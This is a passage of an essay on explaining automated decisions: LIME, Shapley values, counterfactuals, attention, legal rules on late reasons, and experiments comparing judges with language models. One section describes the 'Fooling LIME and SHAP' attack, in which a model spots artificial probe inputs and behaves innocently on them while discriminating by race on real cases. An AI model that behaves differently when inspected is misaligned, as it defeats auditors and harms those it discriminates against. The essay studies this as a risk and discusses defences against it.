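The bigger difficulty is that a lender could justify the refusal very well without mentioning the district. Suppose the letter reads: "We refused you because you have missed a payment and earn less than 3,125 euros a month." The model refuses everyone who fits that description, wherever they live, so the explanation is true. The letter also has all the qualities of a reason, since both facts are relevant to repayment, a lender may normally consider them, and the applicant can dispute either one.

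She might reasonably decide to wait until the missed payment disappears from her record and then reapply. The lender would refuse her again, with a score of −0.3, while someone with the same income and a clean record in another district would get the loan with 0.6. The letter justified the first refusal but left out the rule that would cause the second. A justification therefore has to cover every input the model uses, even those that made no difference to this result. Otherwise the lender can cite only the considerations it is happy to defend.

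This matters more if a machine writes the letter. Górski thinks a language model could produce such justifications from the details of the case and the output of technical explanation tools, but he warns that these models invent facts, and he is working on a layer of logical rules to support them. The rules would need to check both that the letter's statements are true and that it accounts for the district.

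### What people accept

A lender might prefer a simpler test, which counts an explanation as good enough if the people who receive it accept it. This test has some merit. Selbst and Barocas cite work by Tom Tyler and others, who found that people may regard a procedure as fair, and accept a result they dislike, if the procedure treats them properly. If all of a lender's customers think its letters are arbitrary, the lender has probably done something wrong.

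Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested how explanations affect such judgments. They ran three studies, in the laboratory and online, using five kinds of invented situation:

- a lender decides on a personal loan;
- an employer decides on a promotion;
- an insurer sets the price of car insurance from a driver's behaviour;
- an airline chooses which passengers to move off an overbooked flight;
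- a bank freezes an account on suspicion of money laundering.

All the decisions went against the person, because that is when people are most likely to want an explanation. The researchers asked about several kinds of justice that psychologists distinguish, including whether the process was fair, whether the person deserved the outcome, and whether the decision-maker treated them with dignity.

They compared four styles of explanation that would work with any type of model. One lists the inputs with their positive or negative influence on the decision, much like the table of contributions above. Another shows how sensitive the decision was to each input. If a sensitivity explanation changed one input at a time, the invented applicant would learn that an income of 4,250 euros would have been enough, and that no change of address would have been enough. She would see from the list of influences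 that the district counted heavily against her, while the sensitivity explanation would suggest that it hardly mattered.

The style of explanation affected people's judgments mainly when they saw several styles. When they saw the same one repeatedly, the differences between the situations obscured any effect of the explanation. A refused applicant normally gets one letter, so the result suggests that her sense of justice will depend more on what happened to her than on how the lender explained it. Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no best way to explain such decisions. But they accept that asking participants about fictional cases, as they did, is less realistic than surveying people about decisions they have faced.

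In their comments, participants worried about arbitrary decisions, generalisation, and indignity. An applicant from D could raise all of these as objections to the lender's rule itself. A more accurate account of the formula would not answer them, and might well strengthen them.

Binns and colleagues set aside whether an explanation faithfully represents the model, though they acknowledge that this matters if explanations are to be more than "comforting stories". Their results therefore cannot show that people prefer true explanations to false ones. Other evidence, such as the experiment with the misleading attention map, suggests that people often cannot tell the difference.

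People also reject explanations for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Górski describes studies, some of them his own, in which lawyers read texts with marks on the passages that had most influenced a model. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret the marks because they were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument. Tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the ones they normally dealt with. Whether lawyers accept an explanation may therefore depend partly on whether it resembles their own work, which a language model can imitate very well.

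The earlier research that Binns and colleagues review is also mixed. Explanations raised trust in some studies but lowered it in others, when people thought the explanations contained too little detail. Users of one news service said they wanted reasons for its recommendations, but receiving reasons did not change how many articles they opened.

In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) point out that reasons have always made decisions easier to accept, and the law values them partly for that. They argue that technical explanations are extremely good at building trust in a system but fail to serve most other purposes of giving reasons. A company could therefore use them to win trust that its system does not deserve. The paper also urges regulators to reconsider the right to an explanation altogether. That seems too drastic for the invented lender, since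 the applicant would benefit from learning about the 1,125 euros. But the risk of undeserved trust is a good argument against judging explanations by how satisfied people are with them.

Letting people experiment with a model does not remove the risk. Selbst and Barocas think tools with adjustable sliders can give people a feel for a simple model, but may "do more to placate than elucidate" when the model is complex. Even the three-input model could mislead the applicant. If she moved the income slider, the refusal would become an approval at 4,250 euros. If she put it back and changed her district, she would still be refused. She could easily conclude from her own test that her address had nothing to do with the decision.

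## Do post-hoc explanation methods meet the demand?

The invented applicant could mislead herself by moving one slider at a time, even though her lender's model had only three inputs. Real models may have hundreds of inputs, so researchers have written programs that test changes systematically. These programs usually do not need access to the model's internals. They run the model on altered versions of a case, record its outputs and turn the results into a short statement about the original decision. The best-known methods are LIME and Shapley values, which score each input, and counterfactual search, which looks for a change that would have altered the result.

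### LIME: a simple formula for one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for people who must decide whether to trust a prediction. One of their examples is a program that sorts online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain why the program labelled a message "atheism", LIME:

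1. makes thousands of copies of the message and deletes random words from each;
2. runs the program on every copy;
3. gives more weight to the copies that still resemble the original;
4. fits a formula with one number per word, and no more than about ten words, that matches the program's outputs as closely as possible.

The explanation is the formula *g* that makes this total smallest:

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

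Here *f*(*z*) is the program's output for a copy *z*, *g*(*z*) is the formula's output for the same copy, and π(*z*) is the copy's weight. Ω(*g*) is a penalty that rules out formulas with too many words. A large positive number for a word means the program's output shifted further towards "atheism" when the word was present.

The formula only has to hold for texts close to this message. If the program behaves too irregularly even on those texts, no simple formula will fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest measuring how badly the formula fits the copies and reporting the result to the user.

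### Shapley values: a share for each input

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier work to turn them into a general method for explaining predictions, called SHAP. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the person's inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. That change can depend on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

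Suppose a lender deducts 1.2 points from applicants who have missed a payment and live in district D, but deducts nothing for either fact alone. The explanation program compares such an applicant with someone who has missed no payments and lives elsewhere. If it reveals the missed payment first, the score doesn't change until it reveals the district, when it falls by 1.2. If it reveals the district first, the score falls by 1.2 when it reveals the missed payment. The program averages the two orders, so each input gets −0.6.

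For a model with *M* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, where |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S* and *f*(*S*) is the program's prediction from only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

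Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one score per input, only this one combines three desirable properties. The scores account exactly for the prediction, a missing input scores zero, and changing the model so that an input contributes more never lowers that input's score. If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs and the program treats those inputs as independent, the formula reduces to the parameter times the input's difference from its average. The contributions in the credit applicant's table were therefore her Shapley values. With 20 inputs, each input has more than half a million sets *S*, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

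Shapley values remain popular. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) calls them "a convincing candidate" for scoring how much each input contributed to a single prediction.

### Counterfactual search: the smallest change that flips the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out a way to compute counterfactual explanations. If *x* is the applicant's data and *y′* the result she wanted, the program looks for altered data *x′* that make this total as small as possible:

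λ × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first part measures how far the result for the altered data is from the desired result, and the second measures how far the altered data are from her real data. The program raises λ in stages until the result is close enough to *y′*.

Somebody has to define the distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people:

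*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input *k*, the median distance of people's values from the median value. This type of distance favours answers that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to put in a letter.

They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The program looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With a cruder distance that ignored how much each input varies, it proposed earlier grade averages of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, both impossible. With the distance above, the proposals were realistic. A white student with an above-average prediction would have dropped to the average with an exam score of 34 instead of 39. A black student with a below-average prediction would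 have reached the average with both a score of 33.5 instead of 28 and a change of race to white.

The distance can also determine whether an applicant learns about a controversial input. In the credit example, most applicants live outside district D, so the median deviation for the district is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The developer therefore has to choose by hand how much a change of district adds to the distance. If that amount is large enough, every explanation will give a higher income as the change needed, and none will mention the district.

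### What the methods do well

A lender can use these methods with its existing model instead of switching to a simpler and perhaps less accurate one. The methods can also produce short explanations. A well-chosen sentence might help an applicant, while a complete account of the model would be useless to her. Wachter and colleagues point out that a modern network may have more than ten million parameters, while people can hold about seven items in working memory.

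"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" argues that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that none of this requires revealing the model's internal logic. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that he was refused a loan because he earned £30,000 a year, and that he would have got it with £45,000. If he actually earns £50,000, he knows the lender has the wrong figure; otherwise, he knows what income to aim for. The EU's highest court has since accepted that this kind of information could be sufficient.

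The evidence that engineers benefit is better still. The program that sorted messages about religion classified 94 per cent of held-back messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the program's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent.

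Ribeiro and colleagues then compared the first program with a version trained on cleaned-up messages. The cleaned-up version was less accurate on held-back messages (88.6 per cent) but more accurate on the web pages (69 per cent), so a developer who tested only on held-back messages would have chosen the wrong program. Most of the people recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, chose the right one after seeing explanations from both. Other recruits marked words that the first program should ignore. After three rounds of marking and retraining, which took about 11 minutes per series, the programs were much more accurate on the web pages.

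The same team also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some might have noticed the snow just from seeing the same pictures a second time, but the change is large.

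LIME also did well when Ribeiro and colleagues could check its explanations against a known answer. They trained models that used at most ten words for any prediction, and LIME found over 90 per cent of those words on average. These models are much simpler than the ones people most want explained.

### When two methods give different answers

Engineers often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

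Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes when an input changes slightly. On a neural network that predicted reoffending risk from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news by topic. When two methods each listed the 11 most important words in a sentence, they usually put the same word in the same place less than a tenth of the time. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which regions mattered (a correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels hardly agreed (0.001).

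Some of these conflicts are harmless, because the methods measure different things. In the credit example, a gradient method would give income a positive number, since a higher income raises the score. Income's Shapley value is negative because the applicant earns less than average. Both are correct, and an engineer who understands the difference can use both. But in a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86 per cent of the answers about how to resolve a disagreement were either a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing. An applicant who receives only one explanation would not know that there was a disagreement.

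Explanations can conflict even when they answer the same question. LIME deletes or alters inputs at random, so it can score the same refusal differently on a second run. An applicant would be right to complain if the lender's reasons changed in this way. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty.

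*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This might make the explanations more consistent, but two methods can agree on a wrong explanation. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. That standard is sensible for an engineer but low for a letter that explains a refusal.

### A model that passes the test

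A dishonest company can build a model whose faults these methods fail to reveal. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that the altered cases often do not resemble real people. When LIME adds random noise to a defendant's record, it might produce a record with 1.3 previous convictions. SHAP fills in missing inputs with values from elsewhere in the data, which can also create unlikely combinations.

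Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such artificial cases and combined it with two other models. One was completely discriminatory and the other was harmless:

- if a case looks real, use the discriminatory model;
- if a case looks artificial, use the harmless model.

In one experiment, the combined model labelled real defendants high-risk if they were African American and low-risk if they were not. For artificial cases, it used an irrelevant input the researchers had made up. LIME and SHAP relied mostly on artificial cases, so their explanations identified the irrelevant input. In their summary of results from three datasets, Slack and colleagues report that neither method flagged race or gender as important for any test case.

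Regulators need methods that work on dishonest companies too, so this attack matters even though it is fraud and honest companies do not build such models. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to defend LIME and SHAP against it. A simpler defence is to compare the model's results for black and white defendants. The combined model still discriminated against every real defendant, so this comparison would have exposed it immediately. Wachter and colleagues also think large-scale statistics are probably better than explanations of single decisions for uncovering systematic bias.

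### Who chooses the explanation

A company can get an explanation it likes without cheating. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial situations. In a cooperative situation, a firm that builds software to detect skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to have the most helpful explanations possible. In an adversarial one, a bank that has refused a loan expects that the applicant might use its explanation against it, so it has an interest in giving one that is hard to contest.

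The bank has many ways to do this. It can choose the explanation method, the comparison group, the distance measure and, where several changes would each have led to approval, which one to mention. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true explanation that would show one of these choices to be wrong. They think an outsider can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. Someone with enough access to check more could test the decisions directly and would not need the explanation.

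Regulators could take some of these choices away from the bank by prescribing a method and its settings. The American rules on credit refusals partly do this, although they accept more than one comparison group. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would make it harder for the bank to hide an awkward one. Even with these measures, the bank could still choose the model's inputs or decide which counterfactuals count as different.

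Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to leave companies this discretion should forbid opaque models for such decisions and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. Rudin would also prefer this where the stakes are high. Lenders could still write selective letters about interpretable models, since even the three-input credit model allowed several true but very different explanations. But if the lender had to disclose the model, the applicant or her lawyer could check what the letter left out.

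### When a score does not predict the effect of a change

People who see a score for an input tend to assume that they know what would happen if the input changed. The American credit table from around 1980 shows why they can be wrong. Newcomers to an address got 39 points for length of residence, but lost nine of them after six months. If the average applicant got 33 points, a newcomer's length of residence would have a Shapley value of +6. She would soon lose nine points by staying put, although the positive value might lead her to think that staying would help her even more.

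Another lender might give 39 points to newcomers, 45 after six months, and fewer to people who had stayed for many years, so that the average was again 33. A newcomer would get +6 there too, but staying six months would raise her score. Nobody could tell from the +6 which lender she was dealing with.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from SHAP and similar methods can be no better than random guessing for determining whether raising an input raises the output, or whether changing it has any effect. The result applies to reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks. It covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and which score an input on its own if the model treats it separately from the others. The scores can fail because they compare the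 applicant with people who may be very different from her, whereas the effect of a small change depends on how the model treats people almost exactly like her.

A score at or near zero can be just as misleading, because it does not generally mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made this inference, concluding that conditions for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit if their Shapley values were close to zero.

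The theorem concerns the worst case. No way of reading the scores works for every model of the kind, but one could still work for many models in use. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by showing that the methods can also fail on average, both in theory and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They also accept that the scores are reliable for models that only add up their inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) goes further and argues that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions if some inputs are correlated. It recommends scoring groups of inputs instead. For the lender that penalised only the combination of a missed payment and the district, a single score of −1.2 for the pair would be clearer than −0.6 for each, because an applicant who moved away would gain the whole 1.2.

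Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. For the newcomer, the lender could enter seven months instead of five and see whether the decision changes. Counterfactual search does something close to this, which is why a well-defined "what if" is usually safer than a score.

Counterfactuals also have limits, as Wachter and colleagues state. If the smallest change includes the applicant's race, the decision depended on race, but a change that leaves race out doesn't show that race was irrelevant. In their test, the counterfactuals for white students never included race, although the same network used it. The search also treats the inputs as if they could change independently. A refused borrower who follows the advice to earn more may have to take a new job, and then lose points for having held it only a month.

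### The attention debate

Researchers in language processing had hoped that a model's attention weights would explain its decisions. Unlike LIME's scores, these weights are part of the calculation that produced the answer. They add up to 1, so if "beaten" gets 0.7 in a sentence about a prisoner and every other word gets very little, that word could be read as the basis for the model's decision.

In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this idea on models that classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence follows from another. As Bibal and colleagues recount, they first found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. Then they shuffled the weights, or replaced them with weights that emphasised quite different words. The predictions mostly stayed the same, except in some cases where a few words almost determined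 the answer. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention is not an explanation, because very different weights could produce the same answer.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year. They accepted the comparison with other methods but objected to the shuffling, because changing the weights after training produces a model that nobody trained. A fair test of other weights would require retraining the model with them. They also rejected the assumption that there must be only one explanation, writing that attention is "an explanation, not the explanation".

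The second point is reasonable, but it weakens the claim people usually make with an attention map. A judge who sees "beaten" highlighted will assume it was the word that mattered, even though several other maps would have fitted the result equally well. The poor correlations are also weaker evidence than they first appeared, since Krishna and colleagues later found that the methods used as a yardstick disagree with one another.

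Later experiments mostly supported the doubters. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that removing the words that attention ranked highest changed the decision less often than removing the words that gradients ranked highest. Another group found that a significant share of the attention went to punctuation in several datasets. A third showed that a model may attend to meaningless markers added to every document as if they carried information.

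Defenders of attention will find it harder to dismiss the experiment by Danish Pruthi and colleagues, in which attention maps hid a model's reliance on gendered words. The researchers did not change the models' weights after training, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to shuffling does not apply.

Attention does seem informative about grammar. Some parts of a language model consistently link verbs to their objects, or nouns to their determiners, and researchers can use these links to describe how the model generally handles syntax. But for classifying a single text, the kind of task closest to predicting a court's decision, Bibal and colleagues report findings that attention weights do not explain the model's reasoning. Whether attention is a useful explanation therefore depends on the task, and its success with grammar is little help to someone who has to rely on an attention map of one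 judgment.

### What each asker gets

Engineers gain most from these methods, because they can treat a score as a clue and check it. If LIME suggests that a program relies on message headers, they can delete the headers, retrain the program and see what happens. If the clue was misleading, they have lost some time.

A counterfactual is the most useful explanation for a refused applicant. It can reveal a mistake in her data or, if the lender has chosen a change she can make, give her something to aim for. A list of scores is less useful because it may suggest changes that would not help. Neither can reassure her that the lender did not discriminate.

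Post-hoc explanations help tribunals and other reviewers least. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP scores and examples of similar applicants with a different result. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They did not think any of the methods clearly complied with the GDPR, and they judged each one largely by whether it would help a person exercise her rights. The study is small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews, but the experts' complaints fit the Finnish case. SHAP scores might have helped the tribunal identify the lender's inputs, but not judge whether the lender was justified in using them.

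None of these methods produces a sequence of logical steps. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search work from inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish between two systems that always give the same answers. A program of written rules and a neural network that agreed on every possible applicant would get the same explanations, apart from differences due to sampling, although one follows a handful of rules and the other performs millions of multiplications. A Shapley value averages over the orders in which the explanation program reveals the inputs, and these orders are not steps in the system's decision. Gradients and attention weights come from inside the model, but the reader still gets only one number for each input or word.

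Post-hoc explanations also leave out the steps of a legal argument. If a model had predicted the life sentence in Alexy's murder case, LIME might give the word "asleep" the highest score, but the defence would have no definition of treachery to challenge.

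## Are machines held to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet?

Judges and officials also explain their decisions after making them. A judge may decide during the hearing and write her reasons a month later, and nobody can inspect her brain to check whether those reasons led to her decision. Some defenders of automated decisions therefore say it is a double standard to reject post-hoc explanations from machines but accept them from humans, although courts do not automatically accept late reasons from humans.

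### Reasons that come too late

American courts judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it while it was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission said that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this, but the Supreme Court read those decisions differently. The Commission's lawyers also cited its long experience of such reorganisations in the order's defence, but the Commission had not relied on that experience in the order, so the Court sent the case back. The Commission then reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and in 1947 the Court upheld the new order.

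*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned a programme of protection from deportation for people brought to the United States as children. The acting secretary ended the programme in a 2017 memorandum, relying on the Attorney General's view that it was unlawful. Nine months later her successor added policy reasons in a second memorandum, which the Court refused to consider. An agency may explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but it can't use new reasons to defend the old decision. The majority thought this rule kept agencies answerable to the public and spared the people affected from having to contest reasons that kept changing. Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule was meant for arguments that lawyers think up in court, whereas here the head of the department had given the reasons herself.

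English courts are a little more flexible. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a family had left their home in Greece, and the council refused to house them because it was not satisfied that they had suffered harassment there. When the father went to court, the official responsible swore that his real reason was that the family could reasonably have stayed even if the harassment had happened. The Court of Appeal rejected this new reason. A public body may clear up an ambiguity or correct a slip, but it normally can't replace its stated reasons with different ones.

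An American court may even reject a reason that an agency gave when it made its decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary had added a citizenship question to the census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back to the agency.

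None of these courts tried to find out what had gone on in an official's brain. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), American courts have generally refused to let litigants question a senior official about how he thought through a decision, just as they would not let them question a judge. In the census case the evidence was mostly letters, emails and testimony about who had asked whom for what. These rules tie a decision to the grounds on record, so that the people affected know what to challenge and the agency has to stand by what it said.

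They bind public bodies and not private lenders, but they help to show what is wrong with a late explanation. A company that runs SHAP in March on a refusal from January is not necessarily breaking the spirit of *Chenery*. If it kept the model and the applicant's data unchanged, and fixed the method and comparison group in advance, the scores describe January's calculation as well as they would have in January. A closer parallel to *Chenery* is a company that tries several methods after the applicant complains and sends her the explanation that is easiest to defend.

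### What moved the judges and what they wrote

The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s argued that judges often reach a result first and find the legal arguments for it afterwards. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) tested a similar claim on about 30 US federal judges, who each had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case and write brief reasons.

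*Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in seven countries that randomly varied the precedent in the file and the defendant's character. The precedent supported either the conviction or, weakly, the appeal. The paper describes the defendant as a regretful, conciliatory Croat in one version and a hateful, nationalist Serb in the other. His character had no legal bearing on whether he had committed the crime. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than his character.

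The precedent had no detectable effect on the American judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 per cent. Their written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, and did not mention the defendant's character. Researchers would call a credit model's explanation unfaithful if it listed an input that made no difference and left out the one that mattered most.

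The judges may still have been honest. Dislike of a defendant may make the prosecution's argument look stronger, and a judge who finds an argument strong will sincerely cite it. The comparison also works only for groups of judges, because some would have upheld the conviction of either man and nobody can tell which ones.

The size of the effect is doubtful too. Among the 299 judges in the seven-country study, the gap between the two defendants was nine percentage points, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. Since the 299 include the Americans, the gap among the others was presumably smaller. The precedents made a difference of five or six points, which could easily have arisen by chance. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges an ordinary car accident case and found no sign that sympathy swayed them and only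 weak evidence that the law did.

These experiments do not prove that judges mostly follow their feelings. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, call the measured effect of law "puzzlingly weak", but warn that when most of the variation between judges has no known cause, it could come from the law or from something else. *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* (2016) tested 253 sitting judges who were as divided as the public on matters such as climate change and marijuana. Unlike the public's, the judges' answers to questions of statutory interpretation did not follow those divisions.

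The evidence that written reasons are a poor guide to what moved the judge is stronger, because it also appears where the law did have an effect. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to base a judgment on earlier decisions, except for a small set of official Guiding Cases, and in surveys most Chinese judges say that precedent plays at most a marginal role. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave the war crimes case to 48 Chinese judges. Of those who received a precedent strongly in the defendant's favour, 60 per cent reversed the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 per cent of those who received the other two precedents. The judges spent 13 per cent of their time reading the precedent and 4 per cent reading the statutes, yet only 29 per cent mentioned the precedent in their reasons. Judges in both countries wrote what they were supposed to write, even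 though this meant that the Americans discussed a precedent with no visible effect on their decisions and most of the Chinese judges omitted one that apparently had an effect.

In the seven-country study, the precedent seemed to matter about twice as much to judges who mentioned it as to judges in general, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A citation is therefore weak evidence that a precedent swayed the judge.

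Psychologists had found similar gaps in everyday choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation infer a plausible cause for their choice, much as a stranger would, rather than observing the actual cause. On this account, their explanations are right when the actual cause is also an obvious one.

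The experiment shows that people can be sincere and still wrong about their own reasons, but it doesn't show how often judges are wrong about theirs. The shoppers were choosing among identical stockings, so they had no good reason to prefer one pair. A judge has a file full of arguments, any of which may really have persuaded her.

### A language model in the judge's place

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, ran the American version of the war crimes experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. Law students had reacted the same way in Spamann and Klöhn's (2024) *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, which compared 91 students at elite American law schools with 31 federal judges and found opposite results for the two groups.

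Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. Its answers sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the paper drafted by a language model and edited by Posner and Saran, infers that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but a few unsuccessful prompts can't establish that.

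On these two factors, the model's stated reasons matched the influences on its decisions more closely than the judges' stated reasons matched theirs. This counts against the assumption that human reasons are more honest. But the experiment varied only two facts, so it could not show whether something else in the file influenced the model without appearing in its answer. Posner himself is doubtful about the reasons such models give. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), he said that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

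He also suggested that the model is so formalistic because it learned from the "official story" of law, the reasoning in published opinions, and had no access to the unstated reasons behind them. This fits the experiment with federal judges. If judges never write that they disliked a defendant, a model trained on their opinions will learn that dislike plays no part in judging.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested three models, including GPT-4o, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored the justice of the case, and when told to do justice, they ignored the rules, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, so Posner and Saran's failure to shift GPT-4o may have been partly due to the particular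 case they used. All three models are older than the ones now in use.

Katz and Zamir found that having to give reasons changed how people decided but had little effect on the models. This finding matters more for the double standard. A company that requires its model to give reasons for each decision should therefore not expect the requirement to improve the decisions.

### The argument from inscrutability

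The argument that machines face a double standard starts from the fact that nobody can trace a legal decision through the neurons of the official who made it. The law has never required this, only a justification that others can check against the facts and the rules. According to the argument, if a machine can give a justification as good as a human's, the law should require nothing more, even though nobody can follow the machine's computation either.

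Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, call this the universal inscrutability argument and defend a version of it against Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), who object that a description of brain chemistry would never justify an administrative decision, so our ignorance of it hardly matters. According to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, administrative law requires the considerations that the official actually took into account. They argue that humans are not black boxes in this sense, because people routinely ask one another about such considerations, accept the answers and scrutinise the decision in light of them.

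Slosser and Olsen answer that an official's personal motives are as hidden as the rest of her mind, and may have nothing to do with whether the decision is lawful. The institution's reason counts instead. An official asked to explain a refusal reconstructs why the authority was entitled to refuse, rather than reporting her private thoughts. The quality of that justification is what matters, "and only that". They add that people's habit of inventing explanations for their own behaviour is one of the main reasons the law requires reviewable decisions.

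Slosser and Olsen are right that the institution's reasons are the ones that count, but "only that" goes too far. Enforcing the Voting Rights Act is a good reason to collect citizenship data, but the Supreme Court rejected it because it was not why the department had acted. The council's second reason in *Ermakov* might also have been sound. Slosser and Olsen could reply that in both cases the institution, and not just an individual, had misreported its grounds. That makes their position more plausible, but it also raises the question of faithfulness again. If a lender tells someone that it refused her because of her debts, we still need to know whether its system used her debts, and a well-written justification doesn't show that.

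### What a human decision-maker adds

Some people argue that human decision-makers differ from machines because they can be questioned. If an official says she refused a permit because the road was too narrow, the applicant can ask whether she would have granted it for a smaller van. Nisbett and Wilson's findings on shoppers give reason to doubt her account of how she decided, but her answer about the van is still useful because it commits her in the next case. One can get a more reliable answer from a model by changing the size of the van and running it again. But that answer only predicts what that version of the model will do, and it commits nobody once the developers retrain it.

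Human decision-makers are also answerable for their decisions. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues say that reasons have force partly because a decision-maker cares about her reputation and her colleagues' approval, and dislikes having a decision overturned. None of these concerns affects a model. They can affect the people who build or use it, but only if the law makes someone specific responsible for its decisions.

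Judges and their readers also share concepts. When a judge writes that a killing was treacherous, readers can guess how she would treat a slightly different one, because she learned the word much as they did. Even if her reason was partly an afterthought, it helps them predict the next case. A model may use the same word but apply it in ways nobody expects. Bench-Capon's networks classified almost every test case correctly but would still have paid a pensioner's benefit to a child. Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so their concepts are probably much closer to ours than those networks' were, but this should be tested.

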